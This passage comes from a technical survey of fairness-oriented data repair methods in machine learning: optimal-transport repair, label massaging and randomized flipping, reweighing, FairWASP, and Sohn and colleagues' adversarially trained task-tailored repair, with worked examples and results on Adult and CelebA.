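Groups of different sizes are a problem here too. Four records cannot be matched one to one with seven, for example, so the plan has to split some of them. If each record moves to the average of its destinations, the two repaired groups still differ slightly. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each record into weighted copies, one for each destination, which makes the groups identical.

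They justify the barycenter by its effect on accuracy. Suppose the probability of a positive label changes by at most K when a record moves by one unit. Take the best possible classifier, which knows each person's group, and give it the moved records. Its error rate then rises by at most

2√2 × K × D,

where D is the square root of the average squared Wasserstein distance between the groups and the target. The barycenter makes D as small as possible. In the credit example D is 30, so if 100 points of credit score change the chance of repayment by at most 10 percentage points, the error rises by at most 8.5 points.

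The theorem also applies this bound to classifiers that use only the repaired features, but its proof does not cover them. If both groups had identical scores but group b repaid less often at every score, no record would move and the bound would be zero, yet a classifier that does not use group membership could still be less accurate than one that does.

A test of the repair on the Adult dataset used sex as the sensitive attribute, five numerical features and a logistic regression trained on the original data. The repair was then applied to the features of the test records. The disparate impact ratio was 0.50 before the repair, 0.94 after repairing features one at a time and 1 after repairing them jointly, which was guaranteed because the joint repair makes the groups identical. The 95% interval for the one-at-a-time result ran from 0.84 to 1.04, which includes 1, so this experiment does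 not show that the remaining group differences in feature combinations did any harm. The error rate was 20.6% on unrepaired records, 20.8% after the joint repair and 21.3% after the one-at-a-time repair.

### Moving everyone part of the way, or some people all the way

Partial repair can narrow the gap between groups and still leave each person's group identifiable. At λ = 0.9, the scores in the credit example are 573, 623 and 673 in group a, and 567, 617 and 667 in group b. The gap is down to 6 points, but no score occurs in both groups, so anyone who knows this list can still tell a person's group from their score. A model with a single cut-off will probably treat the groups more equally than before, but a more flexible model, or one built to discriminate, may not.

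Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair, in which each person moves all the way to the target with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original record. At λ = 0.5, about half of each group has a score of 570, 620 or 670, and those scores don't reveal which group a person is in. The best possible method of guessing group from score is right for everyone who has not moved and for half of the rest, so it is wrong 25% of the time. For any λ and any selection rule, the two groups' selection rates differ by at most 1 − λ.

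This guarantee covers every model, so it requires a lot of repair. To guarantee that a model selecting 40% of the disadvantaged group meets the 80% rule, λ must be at least 0.9. Particular models usually need less repair. On Adult, the confidence interval for logistic regression reached a ratio of 0.8 at λ = 0.3 with random repair and at λ = 0.55 with partial repair, and random repair also had the lower error. For random forests, both methods needed λ = 0.5, and partial repair gave the better ratio at higher λ.

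Partial repair and random repair move scores by the same distance on average, 15 points at λ = 0.5 in the credit example. Partial repair moves every score by 15 points, while random repair moves half of them by 30 and leaves the others alone. Under random repair, two people in group a who both score 600 could therefore end up with 600 and 570 by chance. If the distortion measure squares the distances, so that large moves count for more, random repair uses twice as much of the budget as partial repair at λ = 0.5.

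### Repairing records that arrive later

A transport plan between two samples gives new values only to the records in those samples. But new applicants and old records outside the samples need repaired features too. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (*Optimal Transport for Fairness*, 2024) designed a repair on a small research sample and then applied it to a larger archive.

The method repairs one feature at a time. It uses the research sample to estimate how each group's values are distributed over a grid of evenly spaced points, then computes a transport plan from each group's grid to the barycenter. To repair a record from the archive, it randomly assigns the record's value to one of the two neighbouring grid points, with the nearer one more likely, and draws a repaired value using the plan's probabilities for that point. The time needed to find the plan depends on the size of the grid, not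 the size of the archive.

The experiment on Adult used 10,000 records as the research sample and 35,222 as the archive. It repaired age and weekly working hours separately for people with and without a college education. The difference between men's and women's distributions was measured for each feature with a symmetric form of KL divergence. The total divergence over both features fell about fourfold in the research sample and threefold in the archive. Most of the drop came from working hours. For age in the archive, divergence fell only from 0.55 to 0.31.

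The archive must come from the same population as the research sample. This was doubtful even here, because before any repair the research sample showed about twice as much dependence as the archive. Picking the right plan for each person also requires knowing their group. Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that archives often lack this information, and assume that it can be estimated accurately.

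A neural network can learn how to move all of a record's features at once. Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trains one on pairs of an original record and a counterpart in the barycenter. The network learns which way to move at each point along the line between them. Repair then moves a record in those directions in a hundred small steps, and stopping early gives a partial repair.

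On Adult, repair with the network raised the disparate impact ratio of a logistic regression from 0.509 to 1.013 and lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 79.7%. The ratio varied by ±0.168, so a single repair could land well above or below parity. An older method that computes the barycenter directly controlled the ratio more tightly, at 1.019 ± 0.013, but lowered accuracy further, to 78.8%.

### Changing labels

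Repairs that change only features leave the recorded outcomes as they were, even if biased officials produced them. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) extends these repairs by transporting each record's label together with its features. Other methods change only labels, so new applicants' records need no repair.

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced the best-known of these, massaging, in 2009. A model trained on the original data ranks people by how likely they are to have a positive label. Massaging then changes the lowest-ranked positive labels in the advantaged group to negative, and the same number of the highest-ranked negative labels in the disadvantaged group to positive, until both groups have the same rate of positive labels. In the running example, it changes 15 labels in each group and leaves each with 45 positives.

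These 30 changes are the fewest that can reach parity. With a budget of c = 0.25, Calmon and colleagues' program can reach the same 45 and 45 by giving every positive label in group a and every negative label in group b a chance of flipping. Massaging always flips the labels of 15 borderline people in each group and leaves all other labels unchanged. This keeps labels more consistent with features, since a person with an excellent record never becomes a negative example. But massaging would break any limit on the chance of a change for each kind of record, and it identifies borderline people using a ranking from a model trained on the biased labels.

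*FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) flips labels at random, with probabilities that depend on the group and the label. It adapts randomized response, a technique from 1965 in which people answering a sensitive question reverse their answers with a known probability.

Flipping training labels shifts a model's cut-off without directly changing the model. Let η be the true probability that someone with given features, in a given group, has a positive label. An accurate model predicts "positive" when η is above 0.5. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels in group a to negative lowers the probability of a positive label in the training data to 0.8η, which is above 0.5 only when η is above 0.625. Flipping a fifth of the negative labels in group b to positive raises the probability to 0.2 + 0.8η, which is above 0.5 when η is above 0.375. A model trained on these labels therefore applies a stricter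 cut-off to group a and a more lenient one to group b.

Earlier theoretical work had shown that the most accurate predictor within a given parity limit uses a separate cut-off for each group. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with suitable label-flip probabilities, the best classifier on the altered labels is that same predictor. The smaller group needs the larger flip probability. With other formulas for the flip probabilities, the method can instead limit the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates. The theorem assumes that the model can use the sensitive attribute as an input, because otherwise the model could not apply a different cut-off to each group.

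The data holder chooses δ, the largest gap in positive rates between groups that a trained model may show. The procedure guesses the flip probabilities, alters the labels, trains a trial model and measures its gap. It then adjusts the guess and repeats until the gap matches δ. In tests with logistic regression, the match was close. On Adult, where the original gap was 0.188, a target of 0.08 gave an average gap of 0.081. A target of zero gave 0.007 and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.0%. On COMPAS, a target of zero left a gap of 0.027.

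δ determines the number of flips. Zeng and colleagues minimize this number, and no label flips with a probability above one half. That ceiling follows from the mathematics and is too high to be reassuring. A data holder who wants flip probabilities below 10% has to try larger values of δ until they all fall under that limit.

### Changing weights

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed reweighing in 2009. It weights each record by the number of people who would have its combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the number who actually have it. In the running example, independence would give each group 45 positives and 55 negatives.

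| Group and label | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, positive | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| a, negative | 40 | 55 | 1.375 |
| b, positive | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| b, negative | 70 | 55 | 0.79 |

With these weights, both groups have a positive rate of exactly 45%, but a model's predictions for them can still differ. The people it later assesses come from the original population, in which group a has twice as many positives, and their features reflect this. When Zeng and colleagues resampled Adult to the expected numbers, which has much the same effect as the weights, the gap in predictions fell only from 0.188 to 0.091.

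Reweighing has no adjustable parameter and gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight. This can distort the distribution of features. If most of the 30 positives in group b live in one city, a weight of 1.5 overrepresents that city in the training data. According to *FairWASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023), earlier reweighting methods did not guarantee a limit on how far they shift the overall distribution. FairWASP gives each person a separate weight, chosen to keep the dataset as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance, subject to a dependence limit ε.

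The limit has the same target form as in Calmon and colleagues' program, except that the relative gap between a group's rate p and the target q is now the larger of p/q − 1 and q/p − 1. Falling below the target by some factor therefore counts as much as exceeding it by that factor. The disparate impact ratio can fall as low as 1/(1 + ε)², so guaranteeing the 80% rule requires an ε of at most about 0.118.

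FairWASP's weights are whole numbers. A weight of 0 deletes a record, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it, so the result is an ordinary dataset that any training method can use. Fractional weights work only with training methods that accept them. For other methods, the data holder has to resample at random, which adds noise. In the running example, FairWASP could reach parity by deleting 15 positives and duplicating 15 negatives in group a, and doing the reverse in group b. It would favour pairs in which the deleted record closely resembles the duplicated one.

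Xiong and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, restricting the weights to whole numbers does not worsen the fit. Each original record has one unit of weight to give to itself or to another record. Once the program has set a penalty for breaking the dependence limit, each record has a best recipient and gives its whole unit to that recipient. Each final weight is the number of units a record receives, so it is a whole number. The proof assumes that no two recipients tie for best. Ties can occur when the limit is binding, but there are so few limits that only a handful of records could end up with fractional weights.

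The same argument makes the problem solvable. A transport plan for 45,000 people has about two billion entries, one for each pair of people. With two groups and two labels, there are at most eight dual variables, so the solver searches for those instead and computes the weights from them.

FairWASP leaves everyone's features and labels unchanged, so it suits settings such as finance and healthcare, where Xiong and colleagues warn that altering people's records may be unethical or even illegal. But a record with a weight of 0 has no influence on the model. FairWASP also minimises the shift in the dataset without capping it, so a small ε can still force a large shift.

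### Which settings limit distortion

None of these methods lets a data holder set a limit on how far a record may move and then finds the fairest repair within it. Random repair comes closest, because λ is also the probability that a record changes.

| Method | What it changes | What the setting controls | Does it bound distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile repair | Ordered features, one at a time | λ, how far everyone moves towards the target | No, the movement grows with the gap between groups |
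| Partial optimal-transport repair | Numerical features together | λ, as above | No, for the same reason |
| Random optimal-transport repair | Numerical features together | λ, the share of people who move all the way | It bounds the share of records changed, but not how far they move |
| Massaging | Labels | No setting for full parity; the original gap fixes the number of flips | It keeps the total to a minimum, but some labels flip with certainty |
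| FairRR | Labels | δ, the gap in a trained model's positive rates | Only at a 50% chance of a flip |
| Reweighing | Weights | No setting | Records stay the same, but nothing limits the shift in the dataset |
| FairWASP | Whole-number weights | ε, the gap between each group's label rate and the overall rate | Records stay the same, and the shift is as small as ε allows, with no cap |

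## How is a repair learned for a particular prediction task?

Calmon and colleagues' program lets a data holder set a distortion budget, but its table grows too large with more than a handful of features. Sohn and colleagues keep the budgets and replace the table with neural networks, which can take many features or a whole photograph as input. Their method, task-tailored pre-processing, reduces the dependence between the sensitive attribute and the predictions of one particular label, without trying to remove every other trace of the attribute from the data.

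### A correlation for any kind of dependence

Comparing positive rates works for yes-or-no outcomes. Sohn and colleagues want a measure that also covers numerical predictions, several groups at once and continuous attributes such as age. They use the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation, written ρ. It is the strongest correlation that two variables S and T can reach after any transformation of each:

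ρ(S, T) = the largest value of Corr( f(S), g(T) ) over all functions f and g.

ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only when the variables are independent. Ordinary correlation can be 0 even when variables are closely linked. Suppose everyone in group a has a credit score of 600, while half of group b has 500 and half has 700. Both groups average 600, so the ordinary correlation between score and group is 0. But a score's distance from 600 determines the group, so ρ is 1.

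When both variables have only two values, transformations make no difference, and ρ is the size of the ordinary correlation. If s is the share of people in group b and q is the overall positive rate, then

ρ = (gap between the groups' rates) × √( s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q)) ).

In the running example the gap is 0.3, s is 0.5 and q is 0.45, so ρ is about 0.30.

The formula also shows that ρ can understate a disparity when one group is small. If group b made up only 2% of the people, the same rates of 60% and 30% would give a ρ of 0.09. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, raise the same objection to mutual information, another general measure of dependence, which is close to zero whenever nearly everyone belongs to one group, however badly a model treats the rest. A data holder with a small minority group should therefore look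 at the rates as well as ρ.

ρ also ignores the size of differences, a problem raised in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023). If an employer offered every man $50,000 and every woman $50,001, ρ would be 1.

### Repairing the predictions or all the data

Predictions made from the repaired features X̃ cannot depend on A more than X̃ itself does. A prediction is some function h of X̃, so any transformation of the prediction is also a transformation of X̃: first apply h, then the transformation. A search for the strongest correlation between A and some function of X̃ therefore already covers every function of the prediction. It follows that

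ρ( h(X̃), A ) ≤ ρ( X̃, A ).

Making X̃ independent of A is thus enough to make the predictions independent of A, but it may be more than the task needs. Sohn and colleagues therefore argue that repairing all the dependence in the data is too strict.

In the earlier example of income and savings, the high earners are the savers in group a and the low earners are the savers in group b. The two features together identify the group, so ρ between the features and A is 1. Suppose the label depends only on income. A model that predicts the label from income treats the groups identically, so ρ between its predictions and A is already 0. A joint repair of the features could still give everybody the same savings, which would change every record without making this model fairer.

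The stricter joint repair protects against unfairness in other uses of the data. If someone else wanted to predict a label that is positive when income and savings are both high or both low, an accurate model would select everyone in group a and nobody in group b. The joint repair prevents this, unlike a repair tailored to the income label.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) re-encodes records so that they hide the group. It uses an adversary, a second model that tries to detect unfairness while the first one trains. The paper points out that using an adversary restricted to the predictions and labels amounts to adding an ordinary fairness penalty to one classifier. If the adversary receives the whole encoded record, it constrains any classifier trained on the encoding.

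A repair can also take the task into account while making the features fully independent of the sensitive attribute. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) look for the independent features that predict the original label with the smallest squared error. They repair the label too, because a model that takes the sensitive attribute as an input could otherwise learn the groups' different outcomes. Their method stretches and shifts each group's data, which gives an exact solution if each group's data follow a normal distribution and an approximate one otherwise.

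If a data holder knows which label users will predict, the narrower repair is a reasonable choice and usually changes the data less. The stricter repair is safer for a general-purpose release.

### The objective

Sohn and colleagues look for a repair map G that will

minimise E[ loss( Ỹ, h(X̃) ) ] + λF × ρ( h(X̃), A )

subject to

average change from X to X̃ ≤ δX,

average change from Y to Ỹ ≤ δY,

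where h is the predictor with the smallest loss on the repaired data.

The loss measures how badly h predicts the repaired label. The fairness weight, λF, sets how much the loss may rise in exchange for less dependence. In their experiments on tables of records, Sohn and colleagues measured changes in numerical features by the average absolute difference, and changes in categorical features by the categorical hinge loss, a standard classification penalty. They also gave each feature its own budget, so a large change to one feature could not use up the budget for another.

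Calmon and colleagues' program has a setting that limits the dependence directly, but this method does not, so a data holder who wants a particular gap has to find a value of λF that produces it.

Khodadadian and colleagues had already designed a repair that targets predictions, but for a fixed classifier. They look for the random map on the features that makes this classifier's outputs least discriminatory, with a cap on the average loss from its errors. Because the classifier is fixed, the probabilities of its outputs are linear in the map's probabilities, and the problem is convex. Sohn and colleagues do not assume a fixed classifier, because they expect people to train new models on the repaired data. In their problem, every change to the map also changes the best predictor, so one optimisation is nested inside another (a bilevel problem). With neural networks, this problem is not convex,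 and training is not guaranteed to find the best map.

The repair map has two parts:

X̃ = G_X(X, A), Ỹ = G_Y(X, A, Y).

The label map takes the features, group and label as input. The feature map leaves out the label, which Sohn and colleagues say preserves the nature of supervised learning. If the feature map used Y, it could encode the label in the features, for instance by making every positive applicant's income end in a 7. The training loss would then be very low, but the predictor would have learned nothing useful. The feature map must also work on new applicants, whose labels are not yet known. Sohn and colleagues assume that new applicants' features pass through G_X before a model scores them, so each applicant's group must be known at that point.

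The predictor h does not take A as input. It is trained only to predict well, with no fairness penalty of its own, so any reduction in dependence on A must come from the changes to the data.

### How the networks learn

The method trains four neural networks together: the predictor, the adversary, the feature map and the label map. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The two maps repair a batch of records, 500 at a time in the experiments on tables.
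2. The predictor's parameters move a little in the direction that lowers its loss on the repaired batch.
3. The adversary's parameters move in the direction that raises its estimate of the dependence between the predictions and A.
4. If the average change to the features or labels is over budget, a multiplier for that budget goes up.
5. The maps' parameters move in the direction that lowers their own objectives, which include a charge for exceeding the budgets.

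Steps 2 and 3 can run several times before the maps change, though Sohn and colleagues ran them once per round on tables.

The feature map's objective combines the prediction loss, λF times the adversary's estimate, and a penalty for exceeding δX. The label map's objective contains only the prediction loss and a penalty for exceeding δY, so fairness affects the labels indirectly. The feature map makes the predictions less dependent on the group, and the label map then moves the labels towards those predictions as far as its budget allows.

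The charge for the features is

λX × max( average change − δX, 0 ),

and the labels have a similar one. The multiplier λX starts at zero. In each round it rises in proportion to the excess, so going over budget costs nothing at first and becomes more expensive the longer it continues. The multiplier never falls, but the charge is zero within the budget, so a high multiplier does not push records closer to their originals than δX requires.

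A budget enforced in this way is a target for training, and the networks may miss it slightly or meet it only on the training records. In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) used such multipliers to limit ρ itself while training predictors. On Adult, with dependence on age limited to 0.2, ρ averaged 0.19 to 0.20 on both the training records and held-out ones. On data about crime in American communities, with a limit of 0.3, it averaged 0.28 to 0.30 on the training records and 0.36 to 0.46 on held-out ones. Distortion is easier to check than ρ, since a data holder can compare the repaired records with the originals before releasing anything.

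### An estimate of dependence, and no certificate

Nobody can compute ρ exactly from a sample, because its definition involves every possible function. Sohn and colleagues approximate it using a neural estimate of a related quantity, the χ² divergence. This method comes from a paper on fair training, *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019), which also penalised ρ using an adversary that searches for the transformations f and g.

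Their adversary, V, receives a prediction and a group and returns a number. Some of its inputs are true pairs, in which the prediction and the group belong to the same person. Others are shuffled pairs, in which the group comes from someone drawn at random. The estimate is

R = average of V over true pairs − average of (V + V²/4) over shuffled pairs.

If predictions are independent of the group, true and shuffled pairs follow the same distribution, and no V can make R greater than zero. If predictions depend on the group, V can raise R by assigning high values to combinations that are more common among the true pairs. The maximum R over all possible V is the χ² divergence, which is at least ρ² and equals ρ² when both variables have two values.

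In the running example, suppose the predictions copy the labels. The best adversary returns these numbers:

| | Positive prediction | Negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.67 | −0.55 |
| Group b | −0.67 | 0.55 |

R is then 0.091, the square of 0.30. An adversary that has learned the right pattern but outputs values half as large gives an R of only 0.068. A poorly trained adversary therefore understates the dependence, which makes the penalty on the feature map too small.

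The objective penalises ρ, but the algorithm penalises an estimate of χ², which equals ρ² in this example. With λF = 10, the penalty would be 3 in the objective and 0.9 in the algorithm. The same λF therefore gives a weaker penalty in the algorithm, especially once the dependence is small.

Estimates can also be too high. If every person in a sample has a different score, some function of the score matches each person's group exactly, and the sample's ρ is 1 even when scores and groups are unrelated. Any practical estimate therefore has to restrict the functions it considers. Giuliani and Lombardi tested the version that uses two neural networks for f and g. Its results varied strongly between runs on the same data, and it overstated the true dependence on points scattered around a circle. They did not test Sohn and colleagues' χ² adversary, but it is also a flexible network and can fit noise.

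Adversaries sometimes fail more seriously. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) describes encoded records from which a classifier of the same design as the training adversary could predict the sensitive attribute only after a routine rescaling of the data. The encoding had hidden the information from the adversary without removing it. This is less likely in Sohn and colleagues' method because their adversary receives only one model's predictions, and when there are only a few groups, a data holder can compare their predicted rates on held-out records. The rest of the repaired data may still reveal the group, which the adversary does not check.

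A certificate would give a stronger guarantee. *FARE* (2022) defines one as a number T that the parity gap of any classifier trained on the released data cannot exceed, though in practice this guarantee holds with high probability. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes that bounds merely estimated from training data can be too low because of overfitting. Its method produces a candidate encoding, calculates a high-confidence upper bound on the gap, and releases the encoding only if that bound is acceptable, a final test that Sohn and colleagues' algorithm lacks.

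### What the first theorem guarantees

Sohn and colleagues' first theorem covers repairs that leave the labels fixed, so δY = 0. It rests on the fact that leaving the data alone is always allowed, since it uses none of the budget. The best repair must therefore score at least as well on the objective as no repair. Write L and ρ₀ for the loss and dependence of the best predictor on the original data, and L̃ and ρ̃ for the same quantities after the repair. Then

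L̃ + λF ρ̃ ≤ L + λF ρ₀,

and rearranging gives

ρ₀ − ρ̃ ≥ (L̃ − L) / λF.

The gain in fairness is at least the added loss divided by λF. If λF is 2 and the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.50, ρ must have fallen by at least 0.05. With λF = 10, the same rise in loss guarantees a fall of only 0.01. A higher λF usually produces a fairer repair, but it also allows more added loss for each unit of fairness gained, so the theorem guarantees a smaller gain for a given rise in loss.

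The inequality also limits the damage to accuracy. Since ρ̃ cannot be negative, the loss can rise by at most λF × ρ₀. With ρ₀ = 0.30 and λF = 10, that allows a rise of 3, which is too loose to protect accuracy for a yes-or-no label, because a predictor that always gives 50% has a loss of only 0.69 under the usual logarithmic loss. At high values of λF, the distortion budget has to protect accuracy instead.

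The theorem does not guarantee that dependence falls. If the repair lowers the loss, the right-hand side is negative and ρ may rise. This can happen because the feature map takes A as an input and can pass information about the group to the predictor. With λF = 0, training would favor passing this information whenever it helps predict the label. Sohn and colleagues write e(A) for how much the loss would fall if the best predictor could use A directly. The repair cannot lower the loss by more than that, so ρ can rise by at most e(A)/λF. If the features already contain everything that A could add, e(A) is zero and the best repair cannot increase dependence.

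For yes-or-no predictions the theorem also limits the gain from above. Sohn and colleagues turn ρ into a kind of distance, d(S, T) = √(2 − 2ρ(S, T)), which is 0 when two variables determine each other. They prove that

ρ₀ − ρ̃ ≤ d( Y, original predictions ) + d( Y, repaired predictions ).

If the original model predicts the labels perfectly, the first distance is 0, and any gain in fairness moves the new predictions away from the recorded labels. In the running example, completely removing a ρ₀ of 0.30 requires a distance of at least 0.30, so the correlation between the new predictions and the labels can be at most about 0.95. This bound is too loose to predict the size of the trade-off, because equal selection rates limit the correlation to 0.74, which a model reaches by selecting 60 people from each group.

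Both halves of the theorem describe the exact minimum of the objective, with the true ρ. The trained networks only approximate it.

### Allowing the labels to change

With fixed labels, fairness and accuracy conflict whenever the labels depend on the group. A positive δY lets the repair create a new label, Ỹ, that depends less on A and that the predictor can still match. In the running example, parity takes 30 label flips among 200 people, so δY = 0.15 is enough if each flip counts as a change of 1. A predictor that copied the new labels would have a ρ of 0 and make no errors on the repaired data.

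The inequality from the first theorem still holds, since doing nothing is still allowed, but it becomes less informative. The loss now refers to the new labels, and it can easily fall below the original loss, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing. Sohn and colleagues therefore give a second result, based on the distance d. When Ỹ has two values, the repaired predictions are at least as far from A as

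d( Ỹ, A ) − d( Ỹ, repaired predictions ).

This is large when the new labels are almost independent of the group and the predictor reproduces them accurately. The second condition is needed because fair labels do not help much if the predictor cannot learn them.

The improved loss can be misleading because future outcomes will not pass through the label map. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that training on changed labels makes a model less accurate at predicting the original ones. In one of their tests, which predicted whether people have public health insurance, a neural network's AUC at the middle feature budget was 0.674 with fixed labels and 0.761 with δY = 0.1. The second figure measures agreement with the changed labels, so the increase does not mean that the network got better at identifying who has insurance. Whether the new labels are a better standard depends on how biased the old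 ones were, which neither figure measures.

The method can also aim at equalized odds. It then computes the penalty's ρ among people with the same label and, for the adversary's shuffled pairs, draws the group from someone with that label. Sohn and colleagues use the original labels for this even when the repair changes labels, because they want the criterion to hold for the true labels of new cases.

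### A regression with two different curves

Sohn and colleagues first illustrate the method on artificial data with one numerical feature, X, two equally likely groups and a numerical label. In the first group, X averages 0 and the label is −sin(X) plus a little noise. In the second, X averages 1 and the label is sin(X) + 2X plus noise. The groups therefore differ in both the feature and its relationship to the label.

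Sohn and colleagues compared their repair with those of Feldman and colleagues and del Barrio and colleagues, which change only X. Those methods bring the two distributions of X together, but each group keeps its own curve. Sohn and colleagues' repair moved the points of both groups onto roughly the same smooth curve, between the original two. They then trained three ordinary models on each version of the data and found that their repair gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

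The example favours Sohn and colleagues' method because much of the difference between the groups lies in the labels, which the other repairs do not change. The label budgets were also large. Sohn and colleagues measured label changes by their average square and set δY to 1, 2 and 4. From the formulas, the variance of the labels is about 4.6, so replacing every label with the overall average would use a budget of about 4.6, close to the largest setting. They fixed δX at 0.05 and λF at 10 and did not search carefully for the best settings, so the example demonstrates what a label budget can do but is little guide to how large a budget a real dataset needs.

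### Changing smiles in photographs

The face-image experiment is a harder test because there are too many possible photographs to list in a table. It used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, with sex as the sensitive attribute and smiling as the label. The predictor was ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and the feature map was a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size. Sohn and colleagues left the labels unchanged and measured changes to the images by the absolute differences between pixels.

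| Feature budget δX | Men predicted to smile | Women predicted to smile | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.397 | 0.531 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| 0.007 | 0.403 | 0.523 | 0.120 | 0.77 |
| 0.010 | 0.427 | 0.511 | 0.084 | 0.84 |

At the largest budget, the gap shrank by more than a third and the ratio passed 0.8. The rates typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so the small improvement at 0.007 could be due to chance.

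As the budget grew, the feature map made men in the example images smile more and women smile less. It mostly changed the expression and did not disguise whether the face was a man's or a woman's, as a repair of all the dependence would have to. However, Sohn and colleagues chose examples that the predictor had classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly afterwards, so the typical photograph probably changed less visibly. The labels stayed the same, so a woman whose smile the map had weakened was still labeled as smiling, and classifying her as not smiling counted as an error.

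The goal of a second experiment was equalized odds in predicting blond hair. The map lightened men's hair and darkened women's. With a budget of 0.015, the share of blond men correctly classified as blond rose from 66% to 78%, while the share for blond women fell from 94% to 92%. The share of men wrongly classified as blond also rose, from 3.8% to 8.8%.

One advantage of repairing images directly is that people can see the changes. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) had earlier used CelebA for such repairs, with attractiveness as the label. About 30% of the men and 70% of the women in the dataset are labeled attractive. The paper's network produces an image of the changes and subtracts it from the original, so a person can inspect what the repair removed. Changes to a table of records are harder to inspect, because a slightly different income looks as plausible as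 the old one.

Larger budgets would reduce the gaps further, but Sohn and colleagues warn that the images may then look distorted and unrealistic. A limit on the average change in pixels does not require the result to look like a face, and a slightly darker background can count the same as a smeared mouth if the total change is equal. To address this, they propose another penalty for differences between the distributions of original and repaired images, which an additional adversary estimates. The sample images improved with this penalty, but they left it out of their main results because their theorems do not cover it.

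## Does the repair still work when other people train the model?

The limits in a repair apply to the repaired dataset, but applicants care about the decisions of a model that someone else trained on it. Those decisions can be less fair than the dataset for several reasons. A new applicant has no label yet, so the repair map lacks one of its inputs. The model may not have access to the sensitive attribute. The data holder also computed the map from a sample, which never matches the population exactly. Calmon and colleagues cover these problems in their preprint, but only for an idealised model. Sohn and colleagues prove results about the models that users might train.

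### Repairing a record that has no label

Calmon and colleagues' table R gives the probability that a record (a, x, y) becomes (x̃, ỹ). For a new applicant, y is unknown and nobody needs ỹ. They therefore average the table over the labels the applicant might have:

P(x̃ | a, x) = Σ_y P(y | a, x) Σ_ỹ R(x̃, ỹ | a, x, y).

Suppose the map moves young people in group a to the next age band with probability 0.3 if their label is positive and 0.1 if it is negative, and 60% of them have a positive label. A new young applicant in group a moves with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. For a young applicant in group b, the map and the share of positive labels are different, so the probability might be 0.05. Applying the averaged map therefore requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

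The distortion budget is also averaged over the labels. If the budget is 0.5 for positive labels and 0.1 for negative ones, this applicant's budget is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the budget does not depend on the label, it stays the same.

With averaging, however, the new features of training records may encode the label. A new applicant's features cannot encode it, so a model may look more accurate on repaired training records than it will be in use. Sohn and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the label out of their feature map.

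### Models that cannot use the sensitive attribute

If a model can use A and correctly estimates the probability of a positive repaired label for every combination of group and features, its average prediction for each group equals that group's repaired rate, so the dependence limit also applies to its predictions. This no longer holds if the model can't use A. In the running example, a repair could leave 45 positive labels in each group, with income as the only feature.

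| | Positive labels, group a | Positive labels, group b | Rate in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 42 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 66% |
| Low income | 3 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 24% |
| Everyone | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 45% |

A model that uses income and group gives each group an average probability of 45%. A model that uses only income has to give every high earner a probability of 66% and every low earner 24%. Since group a has more high earners, its average rises to 53.4% and group b's falls to 36.6%. The ratio of group b's average to group a's is 0.69, although the training labels were at exact parity.

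Calmon and colleagues also assume that decisions follow the probabilities, so that someone with a 60% probability is selected 60% of the time. Most classifiers instead select everyone above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, both models in the example select exactly the high earners, 70 from group a and 30 from group b. The resulting ratio of 0.43 is worse than the 0.5 in the original labels. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their label-flip probabilities for classifiers with a cut-off, but their theorem also requires A as an input.

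For a model without A, Calmon and colleagues add a condition. The repaired label may depend on the group only through the repaired features:

P(ỹ | x̃, a) = P(ỹ | x̃).

In the example, high earners would need the same rate of positive labels in both groups, and so would low earners. One group has 70 high earners and the other has 30. Unless the repair changes people's incomes, the groups' overall rates can then match only if high and low earners also have the same rate, which makes income useless for prediction. Changing features never helps to meet the dependence limit in the original program, but it can under this condition.

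The condition also makes the optimisation much harder, because the map is now a product of two unknowns, P(ỹ | x̃) and P(x̃ | a, x, y). A mixture of two maps that meet the condition may not meet it, so the problem is not convex. A solver that works by small improvements may therefore miss the best map.

Calmon and colleagues suggest two workarounds. One is to keep the original relationship between features and labels, P(y | x), and search only for changes to the features. They prove that for any distribution of repaired features, this choice minimizes Δ when Δ is total variation or KL divergence. It also lets a user keep a model trained on the original data and repair only the applicants' features.

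However, this version may have no solution within the distortion budget, because a person's new label depends on the old one only through the new features. If 70% of people with certain features have positive labels and the map leaves those features unchanged, someone with those features and a negative label has a 70% chance of getting a positive one, which few budgets would allow.

The other workaround is to improve the feature changes and the relationship in turn, keeping one fixed while improving the other. Δ never rises from one round to the next, but the process can stop short of the best solution. The preprint's experiments did not test either workaround.

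### Error from a limited sample

The program treats the shares in the dataset as the true shares in the population. Calmon and colleagues calculate how much the guarantees weaken when the dataset is a random sample of n people. The distortion budget doesn't change because it depends only on the map. The dependence limit and Δ both need an allowance added, which shrinks roughly in proportion to √((log n)/n), so four times as much data cuts it by a little under half.

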